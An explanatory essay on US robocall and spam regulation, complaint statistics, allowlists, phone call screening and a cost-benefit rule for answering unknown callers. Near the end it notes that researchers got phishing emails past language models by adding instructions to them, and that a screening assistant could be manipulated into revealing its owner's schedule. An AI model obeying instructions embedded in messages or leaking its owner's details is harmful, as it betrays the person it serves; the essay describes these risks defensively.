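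New FCC rules on withdrawing consent took effect on 25 November 2026. *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that someone who opts out of one kind of informational call may now keep getting other kinds from the same caller. A patient could stop a clinic's billing reminders without losing its appointment reminders. Opting out of a marketing call still applies to all marketing calls from that caller.

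Callers may also choose a single way for people to opt out, provided they state it clearly in the call or text. It can be an automated option during the call, a standard word such as "stop" in reply to a text, or a website or phone number. Previously, callers had to honour any reasonable opt-out request. A voice agent can recognise "please don't call me again" as an opt-out request, but the company using the agent may now be free to ignore the request if it has told people to use its website.

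Political groups have asked for a bigger change. The Do Not Call rules don't apply to them, so the TCPA's consent requirement is the main limit on their automated calls to cellphones. On 31 August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to waive that requirement for political calls, including those with AI voices. The group argues that AI calls would reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, and that the waiver would remove a burden on free speech (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*).

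Consumer groups objected that voters would face more unwanted calls and more deception. *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026) warned of calls that mimic recognisable voices. In 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire had received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Some laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would have stayed in force under the waiver, but they don't limit the number of calls. At the prices used earlier, two-minute conversations with ten million voters would cost $7 million with human callers and about $400,000 with voice agents.

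Comments on the request closed on 19 October, two weeks before the election. By then an FCC spokesperson had said the agency had no plans to move towards an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). The consent requirement therefore looked set to stay in place for the election.

### Making phone companies responsible

Since many callers are hard to find, regulators also put pressure on the companies that carry their calls. Bercu's group traces a suspicious call by asking each company where it got the call, until it finds the one that let the call into the network. Phone companies must describe their precautions against illegal calls in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, and other phone companies may not accept calls directly from one that isn't listed.

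The usefulness of a listing in the FCC's robocall database depends on the information in it. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports that 49 attorneys general have suggested improvements. In September 2026, the FCC proposed using the database, along with complaints and other records, to publish a scorecard of how well phone companies protect their customers. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026) acknowledges that the companies' filings are hard to compare because they vary in format and content.

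The scorecard could also measure how often companies block legitimate calls. A company judged only on complaints would have a reason to block too many calls, since people rarely complain about calls they don't know they missed. The FCC is still asking where it could get good data on wrongly blocked calls.

State governments are putting pressure on larger companies too. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Begins Phase 2 of Operation Robocall Roundup* reports that a task force of states told Inteliquent, Bandwidth, Lumen and Peerless to stop transmitting suspected illegal robocalls. These are among the country's largest voice providers, and they carry calls for many smaller companies. Stopping calls there could affect many spammers at once, but these carriers also handle many honest calls. They can't listen to what callers say, so they have to tell the two apart by signs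 such as a number dialling unusually fast.

Fines on callers seem too small to stop unwanted robocalls on their own. The FTC has brought 173 lawsuits since 2003 and collected nearly $400 million, or about $18 million a year. In July 2026, Americans were getting unwanted robocalls at a rate of about 25 billion a year. At that rate, $18 million a year comes to 0.07 cents per call, less than a third of the cost of delivering a recorded pitch. Other agencies and private lawsuits add to this amount, and a court order can shut a caller down, but an average caller could treat fines of this size as a modest business expense. Perhaps for this reason, the FTC now also sues internet-calling providers and the makers of dialling software.

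### Are there fewer unwanted calls?

The FTC's complaint figures look encouraging over the longer term. Its fiscal years end in September.

| Fiscal year | All Do Not Call complaints | Complaints about robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.01 million | 3.43 million |
| 2022 | 3.05 million | 1.84 million |
| 2023 | 2.12 million | 1.16 million |
| 2024 | 2.09 million | 1.10 million |
| 2025 | 2.62 million | 1.60 million |

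Robocall complaints rose by about a quarter in 2025 but were still 48% below their 2021 level. The FTC attributes the long decline to law enforcement, including its action against internet-calling providers. The biggest fall came just after the largest phone companies had to start signing calls, so authentication may have helped as well.

But these are counts of complaints, and the FTC goes too far when it describes them as showing that unwanted calls are 48% lower. Its own data book warns that the complaints are unverified and don't come from a survey. The number of complaints depends on three things:

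complaints = unwanted calls × share that people notice × share of those they report

If people notice 30% of unwanted calls one year and 20% a few years later, complaints fall by a third even if the number of calls stays the same. People who don't answer unknown numbers often don't learn what the call was about, so they have little to report. People may also stop complaining because they think it does no good. Very few people report calls at all. In fiscal 2025, there was roughly one robocall complaint for every 18,000 scam and telemarketing robocalls, based on YouMail's estimate of the number of calls.

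YouMail estimates the number of robocalls nationwide by counting those made to users of its call-blocking service and scaling up. By its estimate, Americans got 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, the most in a year and 15% more than in October 2025. The total for the twelve months to July was 48.7 billion, the lowest twelve-month total since September 2022.

Complaints fell by 32% between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2024. But robocalls didn't fall over that period if YouMail's yearly total was about 48.7 billion or lower in September 2022 and higher from then until 2026. So at least part of the drop in complaints probably had a cause other than fewer robocalls.

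YouMail's total is also an imperfect measure of unwanted calls, because about half of it consists of calls that people may want. In July 2026, 1.56 billion were notifications and 630 million were payment reminders. Scam and telemarketing calls made up 2.13 billion, or 49%. If that share shrank between 2022 and 2024, complaints could have fallen because people received fewer unwanted calls.

This distinction also helps explain why complaints rose much faster than robocalls in 2025. According to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 4.1 Billion Robocalls in September 2025* (2025), all robocalls rose about 5% in the first nine months of the year. But scam and telemarketing calls averaged 2.56 billion a month in that period, about 20% more than in 2024. According to TransNexus' *FTC releases Do Not Call Registry Data Book for FY2025*, complaints and YouMail's count of scam calls both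 jumped in July 2025. Complaints may therefore be a fairly good guide from one month to the next, since people's habits change slowly, but a poor one over several years.

Total robocalls fell to just under 3.8 billion in October 2025, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025), and then rose again. Scam and telemarketing calls totaled 2.13 billion in July 2026, 6% more than in June but about 17% below the monthly average for early 2025. That is roughly the level of 2024, so these calls have neither disappeared nor increased sharply since voice agents became cheap.

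However, both counts could miss some AI calls. People filling in the FTC's form report whether the caller was a robocall or a live person, and the test by Bhatti and colleagues suggests that many can't tell. YouMail identifies robocalls partly by matching them to known recordings, which should be harder when a voice agent says something different on every call.

### Following the payments

Spammers who sell goods also need a bank to accept their customers' card payments, and few banks will do it. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought products advertised in spam and traced the payments. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The spam came from huge numbers of infected computers and advertised a constantly changing set of websites.

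This makes the bank a good place to intervene. A spammer can replace a blocked domain in minutes for about $10, but opening a new merchant account takes an application, often weeks of waiting, and a bank willing to take the risk. Mail providers would have had to filter out almost all of the Storm pharmacy's 345 million emails to stop its 28 sales, because any one email might have reached a buyer. A bank that closed the pharmacy's account could have stopped all 28, and the spammer would have had no reason to send any more.

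A company whose products spammers counterfeit can make a test purchase and use the card payment to identify the seller's bank. It can then complain to Visa or Mastercard, which can penalise the bank. Nobody has to find the spammer or decide which emails are spam, and honest strangers can still email anyone they like.

The three banks' share applies only to the goods in that sample, and sellers who lose one bank will look for another. The approach also works less well against fraud, because a thief can ask for gift cards, cryptocurrency or a transfer to a mule's account, none of which requires a merchant account. Banks can delay suspicious transfers and shops can warn people who buy a lot of gift cards, but they have to intervene with each victim separately, and by then the victim usually believes the caller.

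## Allowlists and the screening of strangers

An allowlist lets through only the senders on it, so a stranger has to show that they are worth hearing from, whereas a blocklist lets through anyone who hasn't been shown to be bad.

A blocked spammer can come back under a new name, but that won't get them past an allowlist. They have to forge or steal an identity already on the list, and everyone's list is different. A fraudster who can pass for someone's sister gets through to that person and perhaps a few hundred others who list her, but not to a million strangers.

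An allowlist can admit authorised senders without shutting out everyone else. Freedman, Karp and colleagues (2006) complained that content filters had made email unreliable by blocking wanted mail, and proposed accepting mail from authorised senders before the filter could reject it. The filter would still check mail from strangers.

Stricter allowlists suit people who mostly hear from people they know, and many people seem to be in that position. Isacenkova and Balzarotti (2011), in *Measurement and Evaluation of a Real World Deployment*, studied 47 companies and found that 94% of the mail in users' inboxes came from addresses already on their lists. Erickson, Casado and McKeown (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Whitelisting*, ran an allowlist email service for over 120 users. Almost no spam reached them, and the service misclassified less than 1% of their legitimate mail.

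But that 1% is a share of all wanted mail, and the wanted mail an allowlist blocks is mainly from strangers. If 6% of wanted mail comes from new senders, as at the 47 companies, losing 1% of the total could mean losing one in six wanted messages from new senders.

### Seven ways to treat a stranger

The table runs roughly from the strictest form to the mildest.

| Form | What the stranger notices | What the recipient sees | What happens to a wanted first contact |
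|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts only | Nobody answers | Nothing, or an entry in a log | It fails unless the stranger finds another way |
| Silencing | Voicemail answers | A voicemail, if the caller leaves one | It survives if the recipient plays the message |
| Challenge-response email | An automatic reply asks for proof that the sender is human | Nothing yet, or a daily list of held mail | It arrives once the sender gives the proof |
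| Automated question on the phone | A synthetic voice asks for a name and a reason | The caller's answer in writing | The phone rings if the caller answers |
| Approval of each new sender | Nothing | A request to accept or refuse the sender | It waits for a decision |
| Folder for unknown senders | Nothing | An entry in a separate list | It waits until the recipient looks there |
| Separate addresses for separate purposes | Nothing | The message, and which address it came to | It arrives unless the recipient has closed that address |

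The milder forms of screening are easier on strangers but give them less information. A caller who reaches voicemail knows to leave a message or try again, but someone whose text goes to an unknown-senders folder gets no notice of it, just like someone whose email goes to junk.

A contacts-only rule can have exceptions. Australian Apple News' *Stop scam calls on your iPhone without missing important unknown callers* (2026) describes Focus, an iPhone setting that can silence everyone except chosen people. Focus can also let through a second call from the same person within three minutes, on the theory that someone who calls straight back has a good reason. Robocallers could learn to get through by calling everyone twice, which would only double a very small cost.

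When someone gives each sender a separate address, the address itself serves as permission to write. Clayton (2006), in *Automating responses to email challenges*, describes giving each company its own address, such as one beginning "amazon@" for Amazon. If spam arrives at one of these addresses, its owner knows which company leaked it and can close it without losing mail from anyone else. Some mail software can also create addresses that expire, so that a shop can write about an order but can't advertise for years afterwards. Separate addresses are hard to keep track of, however. Clayton had forgotten which ones were in use and so couldn't discard mail sent to unfamiliar ones.

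Most people can't have a separate phone number for every shop, but they can withhold the one they have. In *Call Screening has made a big difference to my iPhone experience*, Lovejoy (2026) describes entering a fictitious number when a web form requires one for no good reason. The number comes from a range that the UK's telecoms regulator keeps unallocated. The company then can't call, even about a problem with the order.

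### How phones question a caller

Apple added Call Screening to the iPhone with iOS 26, in September 2025. Apple's *Manage unknown callers on iPhone* describes three settings for calls from numbers that aren't in the owner's contacts. "Never" lets the calls ring as usual, and "Silence" sends them to voicemail. With "Ask Reason for Calling", the phone answers without ringing, and a synthetic voice asks for the caller's name and reason for calling. The phone then rings and displays the answer. Screening is off while the phone is roaming and for 24 hours after the owner calls emergency services, presumably so that an ambulance crew can call back.

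Google's version, Call Screen, also tries to recognise spam. According to Google's *Screen your calls before you answer them*, the phone asks who is calling and why, shows a live transcript, and hangs up if it classifies the call as spam. Otherwise it rings. The owner can also screen a call by hand and tap a reply, such as asking whether the matter is urgent.

Hiya, a company that sells spam protection and caller labels, points out that Apple's Call Screening doesn't judge whether a call is wanted. Anyone who answers the screening question can make the phone ring. This avoids hanging up on a wanted caller by mistake, but spammers can still get through. Google warns that its software doesn't always understand what a caller said, so a strong accent or a bad line could matter more on a phone that can hang up by itself.

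Both companies' systems are off until the owner turns them on. Apple (2025) describes the folder for texts from unknown senders as optional too, although a separate filter for spam texts works automatically. Google notes on its store page that Call Screen isn't on by default. It screens calls automatically only on Pixel phones in the United States, but owners in ten countries can screen calls by hand. The next iPhone software, iOS 27, came out in September 2026 and seems not to have changed screening. MacRumors' *iOS 27* lists one major change to the Phone app, which now shows details such as a booking code when the owner calls a company.

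It's unclear how many people use these tools. Voxco's *iOS 26 Call Screening* puts adoption on Android phones below 4%, but it gives no source, and Voxco sells survey software to companies that would like the number to be low. *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (Miller, 2026) covers Apple's figures on the uptake of iOS 26, but those show only how many phones could screen calls. Callers may not be able to measure this either. Hiya warns that a conversation with the screening voice can count as an "answered" call, even if the phone's owner never picks up.

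### Why challenge-response email failed

Email had its own version of call screening, the challenge-response system, more than twenty years earlier. The system holds the first email from an unknown address and automatically replies with a challenge, usually a link to a CAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA is a picture of distorted letters that people can read more easily than software can. Once the sender types the letters, the system delivers the email and adds the sender to the recipient's allowlist.

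Templeton, in *Proper principles for Challenge/Response anti-spam systems*, recalls writing one of the first challenge/response systems in 1997. At one point about 40 companies offered them, according to InternetNews' *Mailblocks to marketers we can be friends*, and the American internet provider EarthLink had just introduced one. They never became common, and the study by Isacenkova and Balzarotti suggests why.

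The 47 companies had 19,426 users on such a system and received about 90 million emails in the second half of 2010. Simple checks and ordinary filters removed most of the spam first, but the systems still sent 4.3 million challenges. About half of these never reached anyone, mostly because the address didn't exist, and people solved only about 151,000, or 3.5% of the total.

So few people solved the challenges because most were replies to spam, and spammers forge the sender's address. The challenge goes to a made-up address or to an innocent person who has never heard of the recipient. Clayton was receiving around 4,000 automatic reports and replies a day about spam that other people had sent using Clayton's domain. Some were challenges, and Clayton wrote software to answer them so that the spam would arrive and the recipients would give up on the system. At the 47 companies, strangers seem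 to have solved a challenge for somebody else's spam about once in every 10,000 challenges.

Misdirected challenges can also reach the unused addresses that blocklist operators keep to catch spammers. The server that sent the challenge may then be put on a blocklist. Three quarters of the servers were never on a blocklist in more than four months, but four were on at least one for 17 to 129 days.

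A better filter doesn't solve the problem, because challenges are only needed when the filter can't tell spam from wanted mail, and in that case many of them will go to forged addresses. Isacenkova and Balzarotti consider this an unavoidable limitation. Sender authentication can prevent some of these challenges, since a system can skip the challenge when an email fails SPF, the check on which servers may send a domain's mail. In their test, this would have removed only 2.5% of the bad challenges. It would probably remove more now that large providers require authentication from bulk senders.

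Quarantine also held email from strangers that recipients wanted. Senders freed some emails by solving a challenge, and recipients freed about 56,000 more, or 27% of all the emails released, after spotting them in a daily list of held mail. Nobody knows how many wanted emails both sides missed. Some came from automatic systems, such as a shop's order confirmations, with no person to solve a challenge. Other senders may have been suspicious, because a challenge asks them to click a link in an unexpected email, and Ask Leo!'s *What’s This Confirmation Request I Got When I Emailed Someone?* advises people to delete such a message if they don't quickly understand what it is.

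Recipients who didn't want to miss anything had to read through the held mail, and a reviewer for eWeek objected that they may as well look through the inbox. The other common complaint, that allowlists take too much work to maintain, has less support. Users' lists gained an average of 0.3 entries a day, and the software added many of these automatically when the user wrote to someone.

The challenges also let through senders who were willing to answer them, whether or not the recipients wanted their mail. In some mailings that looked like newsletters or marketing, senders solved as many as 97% of the challenges.

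### Does call screening have the same faults?

Call screening avoids the worst problem with email challenges, which go to an innocent person when a spammer forges that person's address. The phone questions the caller during the call, so the question reaches the caller even if the number is fake. A filter can't lose the question, and the answer comes in seconds instead of half an hour. The allowlist is also easy to maintain because people already keep their contacts on their phones.

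A contact list works less well for organisations that call from many numbers. Tom's Guide's *I haven’t answered a scam call in months* gives the example of doctors' offices as one reason to screen unknown calls rather than silence them. But SA Observer's *Apple Is Bringing the “Phone” Back to iPhone* reports that screening has mixed results with delivery and service calls.

A developer tested on a trial version of iOS 26.1 what happens when a caller hangs up at the screening question, and posted the results on Apple's developer forum as *Call Screening breaks in a multitude of ways*. The developer saw the same problems on iOS 26.0. The phone's screen didn't light up while the caller was hearing the question. When the caller hung up without answering, the Mac showed a missed-call notice, but the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch did not. The owner could still find the call in the call list. When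 the caller answered the question, the iPhone rang and later showed a missed-call notice as it should.

AeroStud1026 described a different fault in *Call screening* on MacRumors' forum, where calls from unknown numbers appeared in the log without ringing or being screened. Both reports concern early versions of iOS 26, and Apple may have fixed the problems since. If they persist, an owner could lose calls much as users of challenge-response email lost messages. Callers also have good reasons to hang up on a synthetic voice. They may take it for a scam or voicemail, or they may be delivering a parcel and have no time.

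Screening also raises the cost of a call more for a person than for a machine. If the question and answer take 15 seconds, they add about 8 cents to a call by a person paid $20 an hour, and half a cent to a call by a voice agent at the Chinese price of two cents a minute.

### Ways round an allowlist

The lawful way to get onto a person's allowlist is to ask. Hiya tells businesses to remind customers to save the company's number. Political campaigns are doing something similar, according to Campaigns & Elections' *iOS 26 is Out Next Week. Here’s What Campaigners Should Know*. WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, invites donors to download a contact card for the organisation that will be texting them. Campaigns can also recruit volunteers to write to their own friends, whose phones already have the volunteers' numbers.

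A fraudster can get past an allowlist by displaying a number that is on it. This is hard to do in bulk with relatives' numbers, because each family's are different, but much easier with the number of a bank or hospital, which is public and saved on thousands of phones. Apple advises people to add their doctor's office and their child's school to their contacts so that those calls always get through. This is sensible, but it fills the allowlist with numbers that anyone can look up. Phone companies' call signing will catch some of the forgeries.

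The best defence is to hang up and call back on a number that the recipient already has. A fraudster who spoofs a number controls only what appears on the recipient's screen, so the call back goes to the number's real owner. This defence fails if the recipient calls a number that the stranger supplied. The fake invoices that Park and colleagues collected lead people to a fraudster in this way.

Stealing an email account is more powerful than forging a name, because messages sent from the account pass every authentication check. The fraudster can write to everyone in the victim's address book, and if 200 people have the victim on their allowlists, the fraudster can get past all 200 with one stolen password. A recipient who is suspicious has to check by phone or in person, since the fraudster will read any emailed reply. A fraudster can also persuade a phone company to move a customer's number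 to a new SIM card, in which case calling that number reaches the fraudster.

Cloned voices make it harder for recipients to judge whether a call is genuine. The caller may sound like the recipient's daughter and say she has lost her phone and needs money at once. The lost phone explains the unfamiliar number and gives the recipient a reason not to call her usual one. Families can prepare by agreeing on a password face to face and asking for it whenever a relative calls for money. It should be something nobody could find on social media, and they shouldn't send it by email or text, where someone who steals an account could find it. A frightened relative may forget the password, so calling another family member is a useful second check.

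Finally, a caller can give the screening voice a good answer. Spammers used to rarely answer email challenges. Isacenkova and Balzarotti never saw more than five attempts at one CAPTCHA, which suggested that nobody was using software to attack the CAPTCHAs. They accepted that a challenge can't stop an attacker who reads it and replies, but cited an estimate that only one spam email in 5,000 was aimed at a particular person. AI has made it easier to target people individually. A voice agent can give a name and a plausible reason on every call, and Hiya already advises businesses to make sure their voice agents can answer Apple's screening question.

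Suppose, using invented figures, that someone gets 100 calls from unknown numbers, of which 20 are wanted. At first, 16 of the wanted callers answer the screening question, but only eight of the unwanted ones do, because most robocalls just play a recording. The phone rings 24 times, and two thirds of those calls are wanted. If voice agents raise the number of unwanted callers who answer to 60, the phone rings 76 times and only 21% of the calls are wanted. That is hardly better than the 20% without screening, and four wanted callers have still hung up. The owner can read the stated reasons before picking up, but fraudsters will give whatever reason is most likely to get the call answered.

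Some newer defences therefore start after the owner picks up. Google's phones can listen for suspicious patterns during a call, such as a supposed banker who urgently wants a transfer, and warn the owner. Apple's iOS 27 has a similar feature, Impersonation Risk Detection, which is off by default. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27 adds scam-prevention feature to iPhone, here’s how to enable it*, says it is needed because screening can't prevent a scam if the owner goes along with it. Chawake (2026), in *Your iPhone will soon call your scammer’s bluff*, says iOS 27 watches for suspicious behaviour during payments as well as calls and texts. These warnings could help against a caller with a stolen number or a cloned voice, because they don't depend on who the caller appears to be.

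### A doctor, a courier, a school and a lost friend

When a new doctor calls from a number the patient has never seen, "Silence" sends the call to voicemail. That doesn't help if the doctor won't leave a message, and doctors at the Derbyshire trust won't unless the patient has agreed to one. Screening lets the doctor speak, but a doctor who is careful about voicemail may also be reluctant to tell a machine why they are calling. A short answer such as "Dr Shah, about Tuesday's appointment" would probably be enough. Australian Apple News warns that a Focus setting may still keep the phone quiet, and Apple hasn't documented which setting takes priority.

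A courier outside a locked building may ring once from a personal mobile and leave after a minute, so a voicemail heard that evening is too late. Screening works if the courier says "parcel" and the owner is near the phone. Allowing repeated calls can help under Focus, but "Silence" sends the second call to voicemail too.

Calls from a school are harder to screen. A parent who has saved the office number may think the problem is solved, but the nurse calls from another line. If the nurse gives the school's name and the child's, any parent will pick up, but they would also pick up for a fraudster who had found those names online. For these calls, screening should be used only to decide whether to answer. Before sending money or agreeing to let someone collect the child, the parent can call the office on the saved number.

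A screening question does the least harm to an old friend who lost touch years ago. The call is usually not urgent, and the recipient will recognize the friend's name, whereas a bulk caller would have to find out which name to use. Voicemail would work almost as well. A contacts-only rule would block the friend, and so would separate addresses if the only one the friend knew had closed.

### Assistants at both ends of the call

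Call screening already uses a simple assistant. Google's phones offer preset replies and can now also generate suggested replies based on what the caller has said. A more capable assistant could ask follow-up questions, check the owner's calendar and handle the call without ringing the phone. For example, it could tell a courier to leave a parcel with a neighbour or confirm an appointment with a clinic.

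Having an assistant screen calls would be much cheaper for the owner. Answering 100 unknown callers a month for 30 seconds each costs the owner about $21 of time at $25 an hour. An assistant could do it for $1 at two cents a minute. Callers would also pay for the time their own agents spent talking, usually without reaching a person.

Callers have assistants too. Google's phones will wait on hold for their owners, and Hiya wants to prepare voice agents to answer Apple's question, in which case software would be talking to software. Once both sides use agents for most calls, the agents will have little need to speak aloud. They could exchange a short message with the caller's name, purpose and urgency, and a signature to prove where it came from. Two friends' assistants could arrange dinner this way in a second.

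The signature would verify who was calling, but not whether the caller's other claims were true. Any agent can claim that its business is urgent. It could also try to manipulate the other agent. Hasan and colleagues got some phishing emails past language models by adding instructions to the emails. An assistant with access to a calendar can reveal more than a mail filter can. If it tells a stranger that its owner is abroad until Friday, the stranger could use that to plan a burglary.

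Mistakes would be hard to notice. If an assistant wrongly turns away an old friend, the phone doesn't ring and the owner has no reason to suspect a mistake. Google's phones save a transcript of every screened call, so the owner can check for mistakes, but reading every transcript means screening the calls personally again.

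## When ignoring strangers is rational

Until assistants can screen calls reliably, people have to decide for themselves what to do when an unknown number rings. The argument for ignoring it goes like this:

1. Most contacts from strangers are unwanted.
2. Finding out whether a particular one is wanted takes attention and carries some risk of fraud.
3. A stranger with a good reason to get in touch usually has another way through, such as voicemail or a text.
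4. So answering is likely to cost more than it gains.
5. AI strengthens the argument by adding unwanted calls and making fraudulent ones more convincing.

Most of this depends on who is being called, so the argument can be right for one person and wrong for their neighbour.

### How many calls are wanted

The Huxiu columnist counted 76 answered calls in a month, excluding those the phone had blocked automatically. Thirteen were from couriers or food-delivery riders, and the rest were marketing or fraud. The base rate, the share of calls from strangers that the columnist wanted, was therefore about 17%. One month is a small sample, so the columnist's long-run rate could plausibly be from 10% to 27%.

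An average like this also leaves out timing, and people often know when a wanted call from a stranger is likely to come. The columnist got about two unwanted calls a day, or one every eight waking hours. If a courier is due in a particular hour and has a 50% chance of needing to ring, about 80% of the unknown calls in that hour will be from the courier. On a day with no deliveries, almost none of the unknown calls will be wanted. The columnist could answer during delivery hours, ignore the phone the rest of the time, and miss very few wanted calls.

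Premise 1 is false for some people. By YouMail's count, about half of American robocalls are notifications or payment reminders. *How You Can Stop Illegal Robocalls*, a guide from AARP, the American association for older people, cites a doctor's appointment reminder and an airline's notice of a changed flight as examples. Someone who hasn't saved those numbers could find that a large share of unknown calls are useful.

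People can also misjudge how often calls from strangers are wanted. Anyone who has stopped answering gets little evidence that a call was wanted, but will remember the loan adverts they picked up before. The best remedy is to answer every call for a month and count the wanted ones, as the columnist did.

### What it costs to find out

At $25 an hour, 36 seconds of attention is worth 25 cents, which seems a reasonable estimate of the cost of answering and ending an unwanted call. But the estimate should include only what answering adds to the cost of letting the phone ring. The Huxiu columnist complains that a ring takes over your attention whatever you are doing, and that you worry about missing something important if you don't pick up. People who let the phone ring out still face the interruption and the worry, unless they silence unknown callers beforehand.

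Answering may also lead to more calls. AARP advises people not to speak or press any keys when they hear a recording, because scammers learn from a response that the number is active. This is plausible, but AARP's guide gives no figures. If every answered call led to one more, answering would be about twice as much trouble as it seems.

The risk of fraud depends on what people do after they pick up. Listening to a fraudster's story takes only time. To lose money, the person has to take a further step, such as reading out a password or making a transfer. Of about a million people who reported impostor scams to the FTC in 2025, roughly four in five had lost nothing, according to Quartz (2026). These reports can't be used to calculate how often impostor calls succeed, since hardly anyone reports a call they hung up on. Premise 2 would be false for someone who could listen to any story and never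 act on it.

### Whether the stranger has another way through

The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *How to Spot and Avoid Phone Scams* recommends not answering unknown numbers, since a caller who needs to talk will leave a voicemail. Alex Quilici, who runs YouMail, told AARP that he lets unexpected calls from outside his contacts go to voicemail and deals with them later.

Letting strangers' calls go to voicemail works for most callers who have time and can say what they need in a message. It fails for a courier who leaves after a minute, or for a hospital whose staff don't leave messages. Calling back isn't always possible because the number may be withheld, and an office's main number may reach a receptionist who doesn't know who rang.

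The value of answering a call is only what would be lost by leaving it to voicemail. If a wanted call is worth $50 and one wanted caller in ten neither leaves a message nor tries again, answering a wanted call gains $5 on average, or more if delay matters. If every wanted caller left a full message and delay didn't matter, there would be no reason to answer.

### A rule for answering

The premises can be combined into a rule using five quantities:

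- *p* is the base rate, the share of unknown calls that are wanted.
- *V* is the gain from answering a wanted call live instead of dealing with it by voicemail or text.
- *c* is the attention cost of answering.
- *q* is the chance that an unwanted call, once answered, defrauds the recipient.
- *L* is the loss if it does.

Answering gains *pV* on average. It costs *c* every time, plus an average fraud loss of (1 − *p*)*qL*. The gain is larger than the cost when

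*p* > (*c* + *qL*) / (*V* + *qL*)

The table shows how high the base rate has to be for answering to be worthwhile, given an attention cost of 25 cents and a loss of $1,500. The values of *V* and *q* are illustrative.

| Gain from answering a wanted call | No risk of fraud | 1 unwanted call in 5,000 succeeds | 1 in 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 42% | 70% |
| $5 | 5% | 10% | 27% |
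| $50 | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |

If *V* is $5, the columnist's 17% is above the threshold when one unwanted call in 5,000 succeeds, and below it when one in 1,000 does. The month's 13 wanted calls were worth $65, and answering all 76 calls cost $19 in attention. At the lower risk, the expected fraud loss from the other 63 calls is about $19, so answering gains $27. At the higher risk, the expected loss is about $95, so answering loses $48. Answering breaks even when about one unwanted call in 2,050 succeeds.

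If an interview is worth $500 to a job seeker and one recruiter in ten will move on to the next candidate when nobody picks up, *V* is $50. The job seeker should then answer at either level of risk, even if only one call in 30 is wanted.

One objection to the rule is that nobody knows their own *q*. This matters most to people near the threshold, like the columnist. The job seeker should answer, and the person with a *V* of $1 should usually let the phone ring, even if their guesses of *q* are several times too high or too low.

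People can also lower *q* without ignoring anyone. If they answer but never pay or reveal anything until they have called back on a number they looked up themselves, the risk is close to zero, and the threshold for a *V* of $5 falls to about 5%. Sticking to this is hard. Clayton LiaBraaten of Truecaller, a caller-identification company, told AARP that criminals try to keep people on the line because that wears down their resolve.

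### How much people lose, and where

The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) groups American fraud reports by how the fraudster first made contact. The last column shows the total loss divided by the approximate number of people who reported losing money.

| First contact | Reports | Share with a loss | Total lost | Median loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 284,659 | 19% | $948 million | $1,500 | about $17,500 |
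| Email | 371,651 | 11% | $502 million | $600 | about $12,300 |
| Text | 246,784 | 11% | $470 million | $1,000 | about $17,300 |
| Social media | 186,826 | 70% | $1,858 million | $409 | about $14,200 |
| Website or app | 186,663 | 68% | $976 million | $200 | about $7,700 |

The $1,500 used for *L* is the median loss from a phone call, but expected cost should be calculated from the average loss. The average is nearly 12 times as high because a few people lose very large sums. If one unwanted call in 5,000 cost $17,500, the threshold for a *V* of $5 would be 44% instead of 10%.

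The rule uses *q* and *L* only as a product, which is the average fraud loss per unwanted call. We can estimate it by dividing reported phone losses of $948 million by the roughly 25.7 billion scam and telemarketing calls that YouMail counted in 2024, which gives less than four cents a call.

Most victims never report the fraud, however. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) gives a low and a high estimate of total fraud losses. The low estimate assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it. The high estimate assumes that reports cover 6.7% of losses of $1,000 or more, a rate taken from a study that matched customer records from nine fraud cases against complaints. Both assume that reports cover 2% of losses under $1,000. The low estimate is $31.3 billion and the high estimate is $195.9 billion, about 2.4 and 15 times the reported amount.

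If phone fraud is underreported to the same degree, it costs between 9 and 57 cents per unwanted call. People don't answer most of these calls, so the loss per answered call must be higher. If they answer a third, roughly the share in a Chinese survey that Huxiu cites, the loss is between 27 cents and $1.70. The illustrative values in the earlier table give 30 cents and $1.50, so they cover a realistic range even though the $1,500 is too low and the success rates are probably too high.

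This estimate is still very rough. About half the money in the FTC's data was lost in frauds with no recorded contact method, so the true phone losses could be twice as high. But YouMail doesn't count scam calls dialled by people, and including those would lower the loss per call.

A Harris Poll offers a partial check. According to Allstate Identity Protection, it found that scam calls affected more than 56 million Americans in 2024, with an average loss of $452, and that adults got 17 to 36 spam calls a month, depending on their age. If all 56 million lost money, the total is about $25 billion, or 23 to 48 cents per spam call received by some 260 million adults. That is within the range above, but the assumption means that more than one adult in five lost money to a phone scam in a single year, which seems high.

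Ignoring calls also doesn't prevent most fraud. According to the FTC, 11% of the people who reported a loss in 2025 said it began with a phone call, 10% with an email and 7% with a text, compared with 31% for websites and apps and 28% for social media. Someone who ignored every call, email and text from a stranger would therefore have avoided at most 28% of these frauds. More than 40% of those who lost money through social media had ordered something they saw in an advert.

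### Does AI change the answer?

AI can change the decision by lowering *p* or raising *q*. If the columnist's unwanted calls doubled and the new ones were as dangerous as the old, the base rate *p* would fall from 17% to 9%. That is just below the 10% threshold, so the columnist should stop answering even at the lower risk.

Extra sales calls are a weaker reason to stop answering than the same number of fraudulent calls. If all the extra calls came from harmless AI sales agents, the base rate would still fall to 9%, but an unwanted call would be half as likely to be a fraud. The threshold would therefore fall to about 8%, so answering would still be slightly better than ignoring the call.

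So far, there is little sign that AI has increased the number of calls in the US. AARP reports a fall from 58.5 billion scam calls in 2019 to 52.5 billion in 2025, though these numbers match YouMail's count of all robocalls. Quilici attributes the fall partly to enforcement and partly to scammers choosing their targets more carefully. If that is right, *q* could be rising even as the number of calls falls.

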